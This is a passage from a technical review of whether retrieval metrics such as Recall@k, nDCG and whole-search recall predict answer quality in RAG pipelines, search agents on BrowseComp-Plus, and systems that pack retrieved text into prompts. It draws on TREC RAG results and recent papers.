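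| Variant with the best answer | 0.374 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.569 |

Choosing by nDCG improved the answers considerably with BM25. With the dense retriever, which was already fairly good, nDCG rose by 0.166 but the nugget score rose by only 0.026. This fits Samuel and colleagues' results, where retrieval scores distinguished poor retrievers from good ones but did little to distinguish among the good ones.

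The best attainable scores are probably too high as a standard, because picking the best of 31 answers also selects for lucky ones. The gap may also exist because some of the variants contained a passage or an answer written by GPT-4o. If the answering model saw that text, it could have copied facts from the query itself. Choosing the variant with the rarest search term, which requires no labels, gave a nugget score of 0.377 with BM25. This was higher than the score from choosing by nDCG, even though the lists had a much lower nDCG (0.360).

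### When the pipeline or the model makes up for the retriever

The system-level link on NeuCLIR weakened as the pipelines did more of their own searching, falling to 0.29 for the iterative pipeline. Samuel and colleagues scored each retriever on the original topic, but the iterative pipeline writes new queries in response to what it finds. The scored list may therefore differ greatly from what the model reads. The same problem affects agents that choose their own searches.

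Extra searches can make up for a weak retriever. With plain BM25 on NeuCLIR, the ten-query pipeline covered 57% of the nuggets and the one-query pipeline covered 45%. With the retriever that worked best for the one-query pipeline, the ten-query pipeline covered 60% and the one-query pipeline 61%. But a more complex pipeline was not always better. The iterative pipeline covered 49% to 57%, depending on the retriever, and covered less than the ten-query pipeline with every retriever.

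A model's memory can also make up for a weak retriever. In a further test, Samuel and colleagues had a model write articles about major events from videos, using ten different retrievers. α-nDCG correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy of the articles but at −0.58 with their coverage. Coverage was between 87% and 91% with every retriever, so there was little variation to predict. The events took place between 2015 and 2023, and Samuel and colleagues think that the model relied on its memory of them and used the videos mainly to check facts. They still conclude that the relationship between retrieval and report quality holds for video, but the negative correlation with coverage contradicts the claim that better retrieval coverage produces better report coverage.

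### How much depends on the writing model

A report can also omit facts that are in the retrieved documents. Irankhah and colleagues' system had a nugget gain of 0.91 for its retrieved documents, but its reports fully covered only 46% of the vital nuggets. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first also counts "okay" nuggets and the writing stage used only the top 40 documents. The reports averaged 996 words against a limit of 1,024, so they could not include everything. Even so, better retrieval could not have prevented most of the loss in coverage.

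The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* describes a task in which the organizers gave every team the same ranked list of passages for each topic. Any retrieval score would therefore be the same for every team, but their strict vital scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. These scores were based on nuggets that people had edited and a model had matched to the answers. The range shows how much the writing matters when the search results are the same, although some of it may be due to how many of the listed passages each team gave its model.

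*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of the model and the rest of the system more directly. The team changed one part of its system at a time on 15 development topics, and a model judge graded the reports from 0 to 3. The starting system, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 2.27.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna as the writing model | −0.40 |
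| Qwen3-Next-80B as the writing model | −0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as the writing model | −1.07 |
| Ten of 12 changes to retrieval and other parts of the system | at most 0.07 either way |
| The other two changes | −0.13 each |

A change of 0.07 equals one point on one topic, so most of the changes to retrieval and system design made no detectable difference. Zendel and colleagues compared reasonable alternatives rather than good retrieval with bad, so their results don't show that retrieval is unimportant.

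The writing model also chose the searches, so a weaker model may have gathered worse evidence as well as written a worse report. To separate these effects, Zendel and colleagues gave Qwen3 the evidence that a stronger system had collected. Qwen3's reports still scored only 1.27, which suggests that the main weakness was in the writing. The test was small, and the automatic judgments were not very stable. In a separate comparison on 20 topics, the system's win rate against a baseline ranged from 17.5% to 45% depending on which model was the judge.

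People also want more from a report than coverage. In the official 2026 evaluation, Zendel and colleagues' GPT-5.6 system covered more nuggets than their version with the open-weight model GLM-5 (89% against 82% in the first batch), but human assessors preferred the GLM-5 reports on 13 of that batch's 17 topics. The GLM-5 reports were shorter and easier to read, but Zendel and colleagues could not establish that this was why assessors preferred them. Longer reports tended to cover more nuggets, and the coverage score does not penalize length.

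### Whether the cited passages support the report

TREC's nugget score doesn't require citations, so the track checks them separately. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, explain the method, which the 2025 track also used. An assessor compares each sentence with the first passage it cites and gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Two scores follow:

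- Weighted precision = total points ÷ number of citations judged
- Weighted recall = total points ÷ number of sentences

Suppose a report has three sentences. The first has a citation that fully supports it, the second has one that partly supports it, and the third has none. Weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50. Assessors judged only each sentence's first citation because they didn't have time to read them all, so a sentence gets no credit if only its second citation supports it.

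Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is hard even for people. In 2024, GPT-4o and the human assessors gave the same grade in 56% of cases when the assessors worked alone and in 72% when they saw GPT-4o's grade first. A second person rejudged 537 of the cases and agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessors. Rankings of whole submissions were more stable, with a Kendall's τ above 0.79 between human and GPT-4o scores.

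Submissions with good coverage do not necessarily have good citation support, or vice versa. In the 2025 manual evaluation, the submission with the best coverage had a strict vital score of 0.39 and a weighted precision of 0.36. The submission with the best support had a precision of 0.84 but covered 6% of the vital nuggets. Its label, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it may have copied text from the passages, which makes full support easy.

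A team can also raise its precision without improving the report. When Irankhah and colleagues had a model remove citations that didn't support the sentences they were attached to, precision on the team's own tests rose from 0.73 to 0.93. Recall stayed at 0.73 because an unsupported sentence scores zero with or without its citation. The filter didn't change the sentences, so unsupported claims stayed in the report.

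## Recall when the model runs its own searches, in BrowseComp-Plus

A search agent is a language model that chooses its own queries, reads the results and searches again until it can answer. On a hard question it may search dozens of times. In the TREC tests, the link between retrieval scores and coverage was already weaker for pipelines that wrote their own queries.

The cutoff k is ambiguous when the model runs its own searches. With a single search, Recall@5 is computed on the five passages in the prompt. An agent that runs 20 searches with five results each receives up to 100 results, some of them repeats. A document at rank 30 for the first query may be at rank 1 for the fifth, so it has no single rank. The relevance labels also don't fit the individual queries, because they mark documents that bear on the user's question. An agent often searches to check a guess that turns out to be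 wrong, and then even a perfect retriever may return nothing labeled relevant.

Researchers therefore usually calculate recall over the whole search:

- Whole-search recall = labelled documents that the agent retrieved at any point ÷ all labelled documents for the question

The result depends heavily on what "retrieved" means.

### A fixed collection for questions that take many searches

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find on the web. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that asks for the name of a room that an author credited in the introduction to a bestseller. The question describes the author only through clues, such as being the oldest of three children and having worked as a reporter. GPT-5.4's first search pointed to Norman Mailer and other wrong candidates. A later search turned up Betty Friedan,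 and only then could the model search for her name together with the room.

Nobody can list every relevant page on the live web, so recall can't be calculated there. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a fixed collection. OpenAI's o3 looked for web pages that supported each clue in a question, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer the whole question. This left 830 questions. Chen and colleagues then added distracting pages found by searching Google for parts of each question. The collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words each.

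BrowseComp-Plus labels the documents needed to answer a question as evidence, and the evidence documents that also contain the final answer as gold. If the question were how long Jupiter's largest moon takes to orbit the planet, a page that names Ganymede as the largest moon would be evidence, and a page that gives Ganymede's orbital period would be gold. The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 are gold.

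### What a score on the full question predicts

Chen and colleagues first tested the retrievers alone, using the full question as the query. For evidence documents, Recall@5 was 1.2% for BM25, which matches words, and 14.5% for the dense retriever Qwen3-Embed-8B. They then gave several models a search tool based on one of the two retrievers. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

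| Model | Searches per question (BM25) | Accuracy (BM25) | Whole-search recall (BM25) | Accuracy (Qwen3) | Whole-search recall (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.2 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 25.9 | 49.3% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.2 | 15.5% | 23.0% | 36.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.4 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 10.4% | 7.8% |

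GPT-5 answered more than half of the questions correctly using BM25, a retriever whose Recall@5 was 1.2%. The model's searches returned about 116 results per question, which included 61.7% of the evidence documents. The top 100 results for the full question included only 4.7%, and the top 1,000 only 13.7%. The model's own queries found more of the evidence because BM25 works much better with a few well-chosen words than with a paragraph of indirect clues.

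When Chen and colleagues ran two weak agents, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, with five retrievers each, Recall@5 on the full question still ranked the retrievers in the same order as each agent's accuracy. But these agents searched at most twice per question on average, so they were close to ordinary RAG. For stronger agents, the size of the difference in Recall@5 is a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. Recall@5 was 12 times as high for the dense retriever as for BM25, but GPT-5's accuracy was only 1.25 times as high.

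Agents have since come close to solving the benchmark. In November 2026, Vuong and colleagues reported 94.9% accuracy and 94.5% whole-search recall for GPT-5.4 with their own harness, CORE. A harness is the software that runs a model's searches and controls what text the model gets back. CORE reorders the candidates and returns only the most relevant snippet from each passage. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 84.7% and 91.5% with two other harnesses that used the same dense index, although a retrieval score for the index alone would be the same for all three.

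### Several recall values for one run

An agent's software can also retrieve many documents that the model never sees. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, measured this with Pi-Serini, an agent that has three tools. The first runs a BM25 search, stores up to 1,000 results and shows the model excerpts from the top five. The second shows more results from a stored list, and the third opens a document. Hsu and colleagues calculate recall for three sets of documents:

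- Surfaced recall counts all documents that the searches returned, including stored ones that the model never saw.
- Previewed recall counts documents whose excerpts the model was shown.
- Behavior recall counts documents that the model opened or cited.

Suppose a user asks for the orbital periods of Jupiter's four largest moons, and the collection has one evidence document for each moon. The agent searches for the full question, then for "Ganymede orbital period" and "Callisto orbital period".

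| Document | Best rank in any search | Shown to the model? | Opened or cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Io | 2 (full question) | Yes | Cited |
| Europa | 40 (full question) | No | No |
| Ganymede | 1 (second search) | Yes | Opened |
| Callisto | 3 (third search) | Yes | No |

If the retriever returns only Io in its top five for the full question, its Recall@5 is 0.25. For the same run, surfaced recall is 1.00, previewed recall is 0.75 and behavior recall is 0.50. If the software stored 20 results per search instead of 1,000, surfaced recall would drop to 0.75, although the model would have seen the same text. The model could still give all four periods correctly by taking Callisto's from the excerpt and Europa's from memory.

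The three values also differed widely in practice. The table gives recall of evidence documents for four of the nine models that Hsu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Searches per question | Accuracy | Surfaced recall | Previewed recall | Behavior recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 83.1% | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 | 11.1 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.8 | 69.8% | 81.2% | 43.3% | 30.4% |
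| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.8 | 54.8% | 94.1% | 58.2% | 40.9% |

Haiku's surfaced recall was almost the same as GPT-5.5's, but its accuracy was 28 points lower. With about 32 searches of up to 1,000 results each, Haiku could surface nearly a third of the collection, so a surfaced recall of 94% is unimpressive. Across all nine models, the Pearson correlation with accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is 0.00 for surfaced recall, 0.45 for previewed recall and 0.51 for behavior recall. Nine models are too few to show that the last two differ from zero, but surfaced recall clearly didn't separate more accurate agents from less accurate ones.

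Storing more results mainly raises surfaced recall. When Hsu and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 1,000 for GPT-5.4, surfaced recall rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but previewed recall never exceeded 74.7%. *When Connectivity Misleads* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that collect whole documents in a folder but see only short previews of some of them, so gold documents can stay in the folder unread.

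### Whether word matching is enough

Hsu and colleagues built Pi-Serini to test whether a capable model still needs a dense retriever. They conclude that BM25 can be enough on this benchmark if it has suitable settings and returns enough results. GPT-5 scored 74.6% with Pi-Serini and BM25. Hsu and colleagues also used their own judge to regrade Chen and colleagues' GPT-5 runs, which scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense retriever.

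BM25 has one parameter for how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to a document's score and another for how strongly the score is adjusted for document length. Their default values suit short passages. On 100 questions, values better suited to long documents raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% and its previewed recall from 50.7% to 70.4%.

The comparison of recall in the main results is less convincing. For GPT-5 with BM25, Hsu and colleagues compare Pi-Serini's surfaced recall of 90.5% with 61.7% in the earlier runs. But the earlier agent was shown every document it retrieved, so the fair comparison is with Pi-Serini's previewed recall of 62.7%. GPT-5 therefore saw about the same share of the evidence documents as before, with half as many searches. Its higher accuracy probably came partly from being able to open documents, since the earlier agent saw only the first 512 tokens of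 each. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Hsu and colleagues also didn't run Pi-Serini with a dense retriever, so their results can't show that the two kinds of retriever are equally good under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% with Pi-Serini, well below the 84.7% to 94.9% it scored when Vuong and colleagues later ran it with a dense index. But the Pi-Serini runs had a five-minute limit per question and a different judge, so the retriever may not explain the gap. "Enough" here means competitive with the dense-retriever agents available in May 2026.

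Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for word matching in *Self-Evolving Search Index*. They had a language model write and revise extra descriptions of each document for the retriever to search. All four agents they tested were more accurate with the dense retriever than with BM25 on the original index, but more accurate with BM25 once the descriptions were added. With the descriptions, for example, GPT-5.4-nano scored 64.9% with BM25 and 59.3% with the dense retriever. The language model had already done some of the matching of meanings by adding words that a later query might contain.

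### Searching files without a ranked list

An agent can also search without a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave agents the documents as ordinary files and let them use command-line tools such as grep, which finds every line containing a given string. An agent can search for two rare words together, read the lines around a match and then search for a name it finds there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 80.0% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with this direct search, compared with 69.0% when it used the retriever Qwen3-Embed-8B, and the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

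Precision@k, reciprocal rank and nDCG are undefined for such a run. Grep lists matches in the order in which it finds them, not by relevance, and there is no natural k. Li and colleagues report nDCG only for separate tasks in which the agent's job was to produce a ranking. For BrowseComp-Plus they measure coverage, the share of gold documents that appear anywhere in the record of the run, and localization, which scores how narrow an excerpt the agent obtained from each gold document it reached:

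- Localization = 1 − log(length of the shortest excerpt) ÷ log(length of the document)

Both lengths are measured in fixed-size segments of text. For a document of 100 segments, an excerpt of one segment scores 1, an excerpt of ten scores 0.5 and the whole document scores 0. The formula doesn't account for whether the excerpt contains the evidence, so a one-segment excerpt from a gold document scores 1 even if it is useless.

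Coverage can be a poor way to compare two search methods. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano reached 28.0% of the gold documents by direct search and 56.7% with the dense retriever, but it answered 73% of the questions correctly by direct search and 45% with the retriever. Several gold documents often contain the same answer, so finding one and reading the right part can be enough. Localization was higher for direct search, at 48.4% compared with 21.7% for the retriever. The direct-search runs reached at least one gold document for only 70 questions, so at least three of the 73 correct answers came from unlabelled documents, reasoning over other evidence, or memory.

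Direct search gets much harder as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of documents to 200,000, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 per question. With 400,000 documents, its accuracy was 37.5%. Lee and colleagues saw a similar decline with GPT-5.4-nano, while accuracy with their improved BM25 index stayed stable.

### Comparing indexes and comparing agents

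Whole-search recall is most useful for choosing an index for a particular agent. Lee and colleagues tested each of four agents with six indexes, made up of an original and two improved versions for each of two retrievers. This gives 60 pairs in which the same agent used two different indexes. In the published scores, the index with higher recall had higher accuracy in 57 pairs, equal accuracy in one, and lower accuracy in two. The agreement is strong, although the pairs overlap and so provide less evidence than 60 separate tests would.

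Comparing different agents by their recall is riskier. With the same dense index, Gemini 3.7 Flash had lower recall than Kimi K2.5 (57.3% against 73.2%) but higher accuracy (68.4% against 60.0%). By contrast, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between recall and accuracy across six agents. A strong model tends to write better queries and reason better about what it finds, so the two scores could rise together even if recall contributed little to accuracy. The paper's comparison of agents on the same question is more persuasive. Agents that retrieved gold evidence usually answered correctly, while those that missed it almost never did.

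Liu and colleagues also use recall to sort wrong answers. They call an error a retrieval gap if the agent retrieved no gold document, and a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of errors for five of the six agents. Sorting errors this way is practical for deciding what to fix first, but a utilization gap doesn't always mean that the model misused evidence it had read. Search results showed at most 512 tokens of each document, and Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5% of the questions, no gold document has the answer in its first 512 tokens. On those questions, an agent that retrieved a gold document but didn't open it would not have seen the answer there.

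A model can retrieve every gold document and still answer wrongly, or answer correctly with low recall. In Li and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions correctly by direct search but not with the dense retriever. The retriever had returned every gold document for 59 of those questions. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 57 questions over a collection of 553 million documents, and it answered 68.4% correctly with a recall of 20.4%. Documents in that collection often repeat each other, as in the TREC tests, and the average question has 117 labelled documents.

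None of these recall scores shows whether the answer depended on the documents. As a basic test of this, Vuong and colleagues ran one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, without any tools. It answered 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 80.1% when it could search, so nearly all of its success depended on searching. Larger and newer models may know more of the answers without searching. The test also doesn't show which documents mattered, and the agent's recall would be the same if it had ignored all but one of the documents it retrieved.

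## Passages that are retrieved but cut before the model reads them

Like search agents, systems that search only once can retrieve text the model never sees. The passages may be longer than the developer wants in the prompt, since longer prompts cost more and every model has a maximum input length. Software then packs the prompt by choosing passages or sentences that fit within a token limit. Recall@k describes the list before packing, so it can count passages that the model never reads.

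Limits vary widely. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* documents a tool due to shut down in August 2026. It gives a limit of 16,000 tokens for GPT-4 models, which exactly fits the default maximum of 20 passages of 800 tokens. At the maximum passage length of 4,096 tokens, only three whole passages fit. A system doesn't have to discard text that exceeds the limit. According to LlamaIndex's *Response Synthesizer*, the open-source framework by default spreads text that doesn't fit over several model calls, and the model refines its answer with each part. Another mode cuts the text to fit one prompt, which LlamaIndex warns "may lose detail due to truncation".

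### A question that loses its answer

*Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) proposes measuring the text after packing. The main measure, answer-in-context, is 1 if the words of a reference answer appear together in the packed text and 0 if they don't. A second measure, gold-document coverage, is the share of gold documents that contribute at least one snippet to that text.

Suppose a user asks, "How long does Jupiter's largest moon take to circle the planet?" The reference answer is "7.15 days". The limit is 160 tokens, and the software adds whole passages in order until the next one doesn't fit.

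| Rank | Passage | Tokens | Gold? | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ganymede is Jupiter's largest moon | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Jupiter takes almost 12 years to circle the Sun | 60 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Callisto is Jupiter's second-largest moon | 40 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Ganymede circles Jupiter in 7.15 days | 45 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Titan is Saturn's largest moon | 55 | No | No |

The retriever found both gold passages, so Recall@5 is 1. But the first three passages take up 150 tokens and the fourth doesn't fit, so gold-document coverage is 0.5 and answer-in-context is 0. The model may copy "almost 12 years" from the second passage or give the right period based on its training. Leaving out the second passage would have made room for the fourth.

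A developer could have noticed the problem by calculating Recall@3, which is 0.5. This check works only when the software keeps whole passages from the top of the list. Bala's packing methods pick snippets from different documents, so no value of k describes the result.

Answer-in-context can also be 1 when the evidence is incomplete. A prompt with only the fourth passage contains "7.15 days" but doesn't identify Ganymede as the largest moon. Sufficient context is a stricter standard because it requires the text to have enough information to answer the question.

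### Results on HotpotQA

Bala tested the measure on 500 HotpotQA questions, using Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters as the answering model and a limit of 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. Bala packed the text for each question using several methods. The simplest added snippets in order of relevance until the prompt was full, while others were designed to avoid repetition or cover more of the question's words.

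The test scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. For the reference "7.15 days", the answer "about 7.15 days" has an F1 of 0.80.

| Measure | Correlation with F1 | Correlation with exact match |
|---|---|---|
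| Answer-in-context | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gold-document coverage after packing | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Recall@5 before packing | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Bala then pooled 10,500 results from three runs, with several packings of each question, and selected the 7,739 in which the retriever had found all the gold documents. In 27% of these, the answer was missing after packing. When the packed text contained the answer, exact match was 0.50 and F1 was 0.61. When it didn't, they were 0.11 and 0.20. Recall@5 is 1 for all of these results, so it can't explain the difference.

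The 27% figure overstates how often packing lost the evidence. Bala notes that a minority of these cases involve paraphrased answers. Yes-or-no questions are another likely source of error, because a passage can answer one without containing the word "yes".

### Whether the measure just restates correctness

One objection to answer-in-context is that it is almost the same thing as a correct answer, because a model that copies its answers from the text can be right only when the right words are there. Bala replies that the measure adds information beyond recall. Recall@5 alone accounts for 8.5% of the variation in F1, and adding answer-in-context raises this to 25.7%. With recall held constant, answer-in-context still correlates with F1 at 0.43. On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two other datasets of multi-step questions, the added share is larger, at 23 and 27 percentage points.

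This shows that answer-in-context differs from recall, but it only partly answers the objection. The measure also differs from correctness, since half the answers in the retrieval-perfect cases weren't exact matches even with the right words in the prompt. But answer-in-context and F1 both use the reference answer, which gives answer-in-context an advantage over recall that is unrelated to packing.

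The correlations suggest that this advantage is large. Gold-document coverage is also measured on the packed text, but its correlation with F1 is only 0.02 higher than Recall@5's. Most of the improvement seems to come from looking for the answer's words instead of counting documents. In Salemi and Zamani's eRAG experiment, too, labels based on the answer's words predicted answer quality much better than document labels did, although that experiment had no comparable packing step. A fairer test of packing would check whether the retrieved text contains the answer before and after the cut.

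Comparing kept and lost answers can also mislead because packing software tends to keep snippets that share words with the question, so it may keep the answer more often when the question is easy. To rule this out, researchers need to change the text while keeping the question the same.

### Changing only the packing

Bala did this on 2WikiMultiHopQA by comparing two packing methods. The first favors snippets that cover new words from the question and come from different documents. The second also favors snippets that represent the rest of the retrieved text, and it chooses those that add the most value per token. The second method raised gold-document coverage by 0.054 but left answer-in-context almost unchanged (−0.007), and F1 didn't improve (−0.008, p = 0.44). Bala attributes this to the answer usually being in a document that the first method already ranked at the top, so the extra documents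 supplied only intermediate steps.

The result fits Bala's argument, but the change in coverage was small. Even if going from no gold documents to all of them raised F1 by 0.20, a 0.054 increase in coverage would add only 0.011. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.027 to 0.012, includes an effect of that size.

Bala's HotpotQA results for the same two methods are harder to reconcile with the argument. In one run of 500 questions, the second method raised answer-in-context by only 0.008, from 0.632 to 0.640, but raised F1 by 0.036. Average F1 was 0.47 higher with the answer in the prompt than without it, so a rise of 0.008 in answer-in-context should add only about 0.004 to F1. Bala attributes most of the gain to 37 questions for which the second method newly included the answer. But the net increase is only four questions, so the answer must have dropped out of the prompt for about 33 others.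 With a 14-billion-parameter model, the second method lowered F1 by 0.029, again with almost no change in answer-in-context. Something else about the packed text evidently matters, such as whether it includes the intermediate facts.

A larger change in answer-in-context did come with the expected change in F1. LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting individual words, lowered answer-in-context by 0.243 and F1 by 0.125 compared with the second packing method. But deleting words also makes text harder to read, so the missing answers may not account for the whole drop in F1.

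### Removing the answer from rewritten passages

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the answer's words more directly. It studies systems in which one language model rewrites the retrieved passages as a summary and a second model answers from it. Developers usually credit the gains to better-organized evidence, but they may also come from the summary simply stating the answer.

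The experiment used HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions for which both the original passages and the summary contained the reference answer. Li and colleagues ran the answering model again after each of two edits to the summary:

- The removal edit replaced every occurrence of the answer with a mask placeholder.
- The placebo edit replaced a random stretch of other text, with the same number of words as the answer, with the same placeholder.

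The placebo measures how much any small deletion lowers F1. If removing "7.15 days" lowers F1 by 45 points and removing two other words lowers it by 5, losing the answer accounts for 40 of the 45 points.

Li and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, covering three families of answering model and three ways of rewriting. Removing the answer lowered F1 by 37 to 65 points on a scale of 100, while the placebo's effect ranged from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 4. F1 was 28 to 64 points lower with the answer removed than with the placebo, and the smallest of these differences had a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 31 points.

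This is strong evidence that the models took most of their correct answers from the summary rather than from memory. The edits weren't perfectly matched, because removal masked every occurrence of the answer and may have changed more text than the placebo, which could exaggerate the effect of removal. But removal also left paraphrases and partial names in place, such as "Scott" after "Ridley Scott" was deleted, which could make the effect look smaller.

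The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that the presence of the answer drives the gains from rewriting, but the results support it less well. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 829 summaries contained the answer. For these questions, F1 was 17.5 with the original passages and 62.2 with the summaries. Yet the original passages already contained the answer in at least 808 of these cases, so rewriting must have helped in another way, probably by making the answer easier to find.

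Adding the answer also had a much smaller effect than removing it. When the summary lacked the answer, stating it in a note at the top raised F1 by 0.7 to 9.7 points in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Inserting it in the middle of the summary lowered F1 in 9 of the 12.

The removal test shows that the answering model relied on the summary, but not that the summary's answer came from the retrieved passages. The rewriting model had seen the question and may sometimes have answered it from memory. In a separate check on HotpotQA, the share of summaries containing the answer fell from 79% to 50% when one rewriting model couldn't see the question, although the summaries became almost four times as long.

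The choice of placeholder can change the conclusion. With the mask placeholder, F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA was still 4.1 points higher than with the original passages, which would suggest that rewriting has a benefit apart from the answer. With four other placeholders, including the word "thing", F1 was 3.3 to 7.8 points lower than with the original passages. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in the main experiment by using the same placeholder for both edits.

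### Longer prompts and longer answers

Bala's limit of 160 tokens is a hundredth of the limit in OpenAI's tool, so packing would lose answers less often in many real systems. Bala also tried limits from 96 to 224 tokens, but these are all far below what current models can read. The small answering model is less of a concern for the practical advice, because the second packing method beat the simplest one by 0.044 to 0.066 in F1 with Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

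When the text is short and the question needs only one fact, a correct answer depends mostly on getting that fact into the prompt. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested FLAN-T5-large, an older model, with a memory too small to hold all the facts. The model answered 71% to 75% of questions correctly when the prompt included the needed fact, regardless of how many other facts it included. With a five-fact memory, five in six failures occurred because the needed fact was missing from the prompt.

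That relationship does not hold in long prompts. *CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the answering model, with limits of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured how much of the labelled evidence remained in the prompt word for word. BABILong hides facts in the text of books, NoLiMa hides a fact that shares few words with the question, and LongMemEval contains questions about long chat histories. Provence is a program that deletes sentences it scores as irrelevant.

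| Test | Selection method | Token limit | Evidence kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | BM25 | 32,000 | 84% | 46% |
| BABILong | BM25 | 128,000 | 92% | 39% |
| NoLiMa | Dense retriever | 64,000 | 91% | 3% |
| NoLiMa | Provence | 64,000 | 33% | 27% |
| LongMemEval | Provence | 32,000 | 4% | 67% |

On BABILong, a larger limit preserved more evidence but lowered accuracy. On NoLiMa, the dense retriever kept the hidden fact in 91% of cases, but the model almost never answered correctly from so much text. Provence kept the fact far less often, but the model's accuracy was much higher, probably because Provence removed more than 99% of the surrounding text. Flash-Lite is a small model and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models may lose less accuracy in long prompts.

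The LongMemEval result shows a flaw in word-for-word matching. Provence had shortened most of the chat messages, so they no longer matched the labelled text, but the remaining text was often enough to answer the question.

Answer-in-context has the same fault with long answers. On ExpertQA, which has long free-form reference answers, it was 0 for every question. Bala therefore offers a graded version. For a 10-token reference answer, the score is the highest share of the answer's tokens found in any 20-token stretch of the prompt. This score had a correlation of 0.32 with F1 on ExpertQA. It still compares words rather than meanings, so it can miss a good paraphrase.

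### A packing fault in a working system

*post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes a hard-to-find packing error in an open-source RAG system. The system had a limit of 4,000 tokens, half of it for document passages, and it stopped adding passages at the first one that didn't fit. If the top passage was longer than 2,000 tokens, the prompt contained no passages, and the model replied that no information was available even when the retriever had found the answer.

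Rajah had already tested and rejected three other explanations for some of the system's poor results. The fix removed the default limit and shortened oversized passages instead of dropping them. On 78 questions about company earnings calls, the score rose from 0.385 to 0.718 with the same stored data. On LongMemEval, every answering model gained five to nine points. Rajah made both changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Rajah recommends logging how many of the retrieved characters reach the prompt, which requires no relevance labels or reference answers.

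## Tests in which the right evidence is guaranteed

Even when a passage is retrieved and packed into the prompt, the answering model may misread or ignore it. To tell such errors from retrieval failures, researchers use oracle retrieval, in which they put the right evidence in the prompt and count how often the model still fails. If it rarely fails, the retriever is the part to fix, but the more often it fails, the less a better retriever would help. Recent tests of this kind have led to opposite conclusions, mostly because their models, questions and definitions of "the right evidence" differed.

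### Splitting accuracy in two

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, define two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions for which the retrieved text is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to answer. Utilization is the model's accuracy on those questions. Adding the questions without sufficient text gives the overall accuracy:

- Accuracy = coverage × utilization + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on insufficient text

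Two systems can have the same accuracy and opposite faults:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 80% |
| Utilization | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on insufficient text | 10% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 45% + 5% = 50% | 48% + 2% = 50% |
| Accuracy if coverage rose to 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy if utilization rose to 100% | 55% | 82% |

System A needs a better retriever, and system B needs a better reader. The two systems answer equally well, but a developer who compared only their retrievers would prefer B's.

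The last two rows are based on the optimistic assumption that improving one part leaves the other numbers unchanged. The questions a retriever fails on may also be harder to answer even with the evidence. An oracle test avoids this assumption because it measures the model on every question, including those for which retrieval failed.

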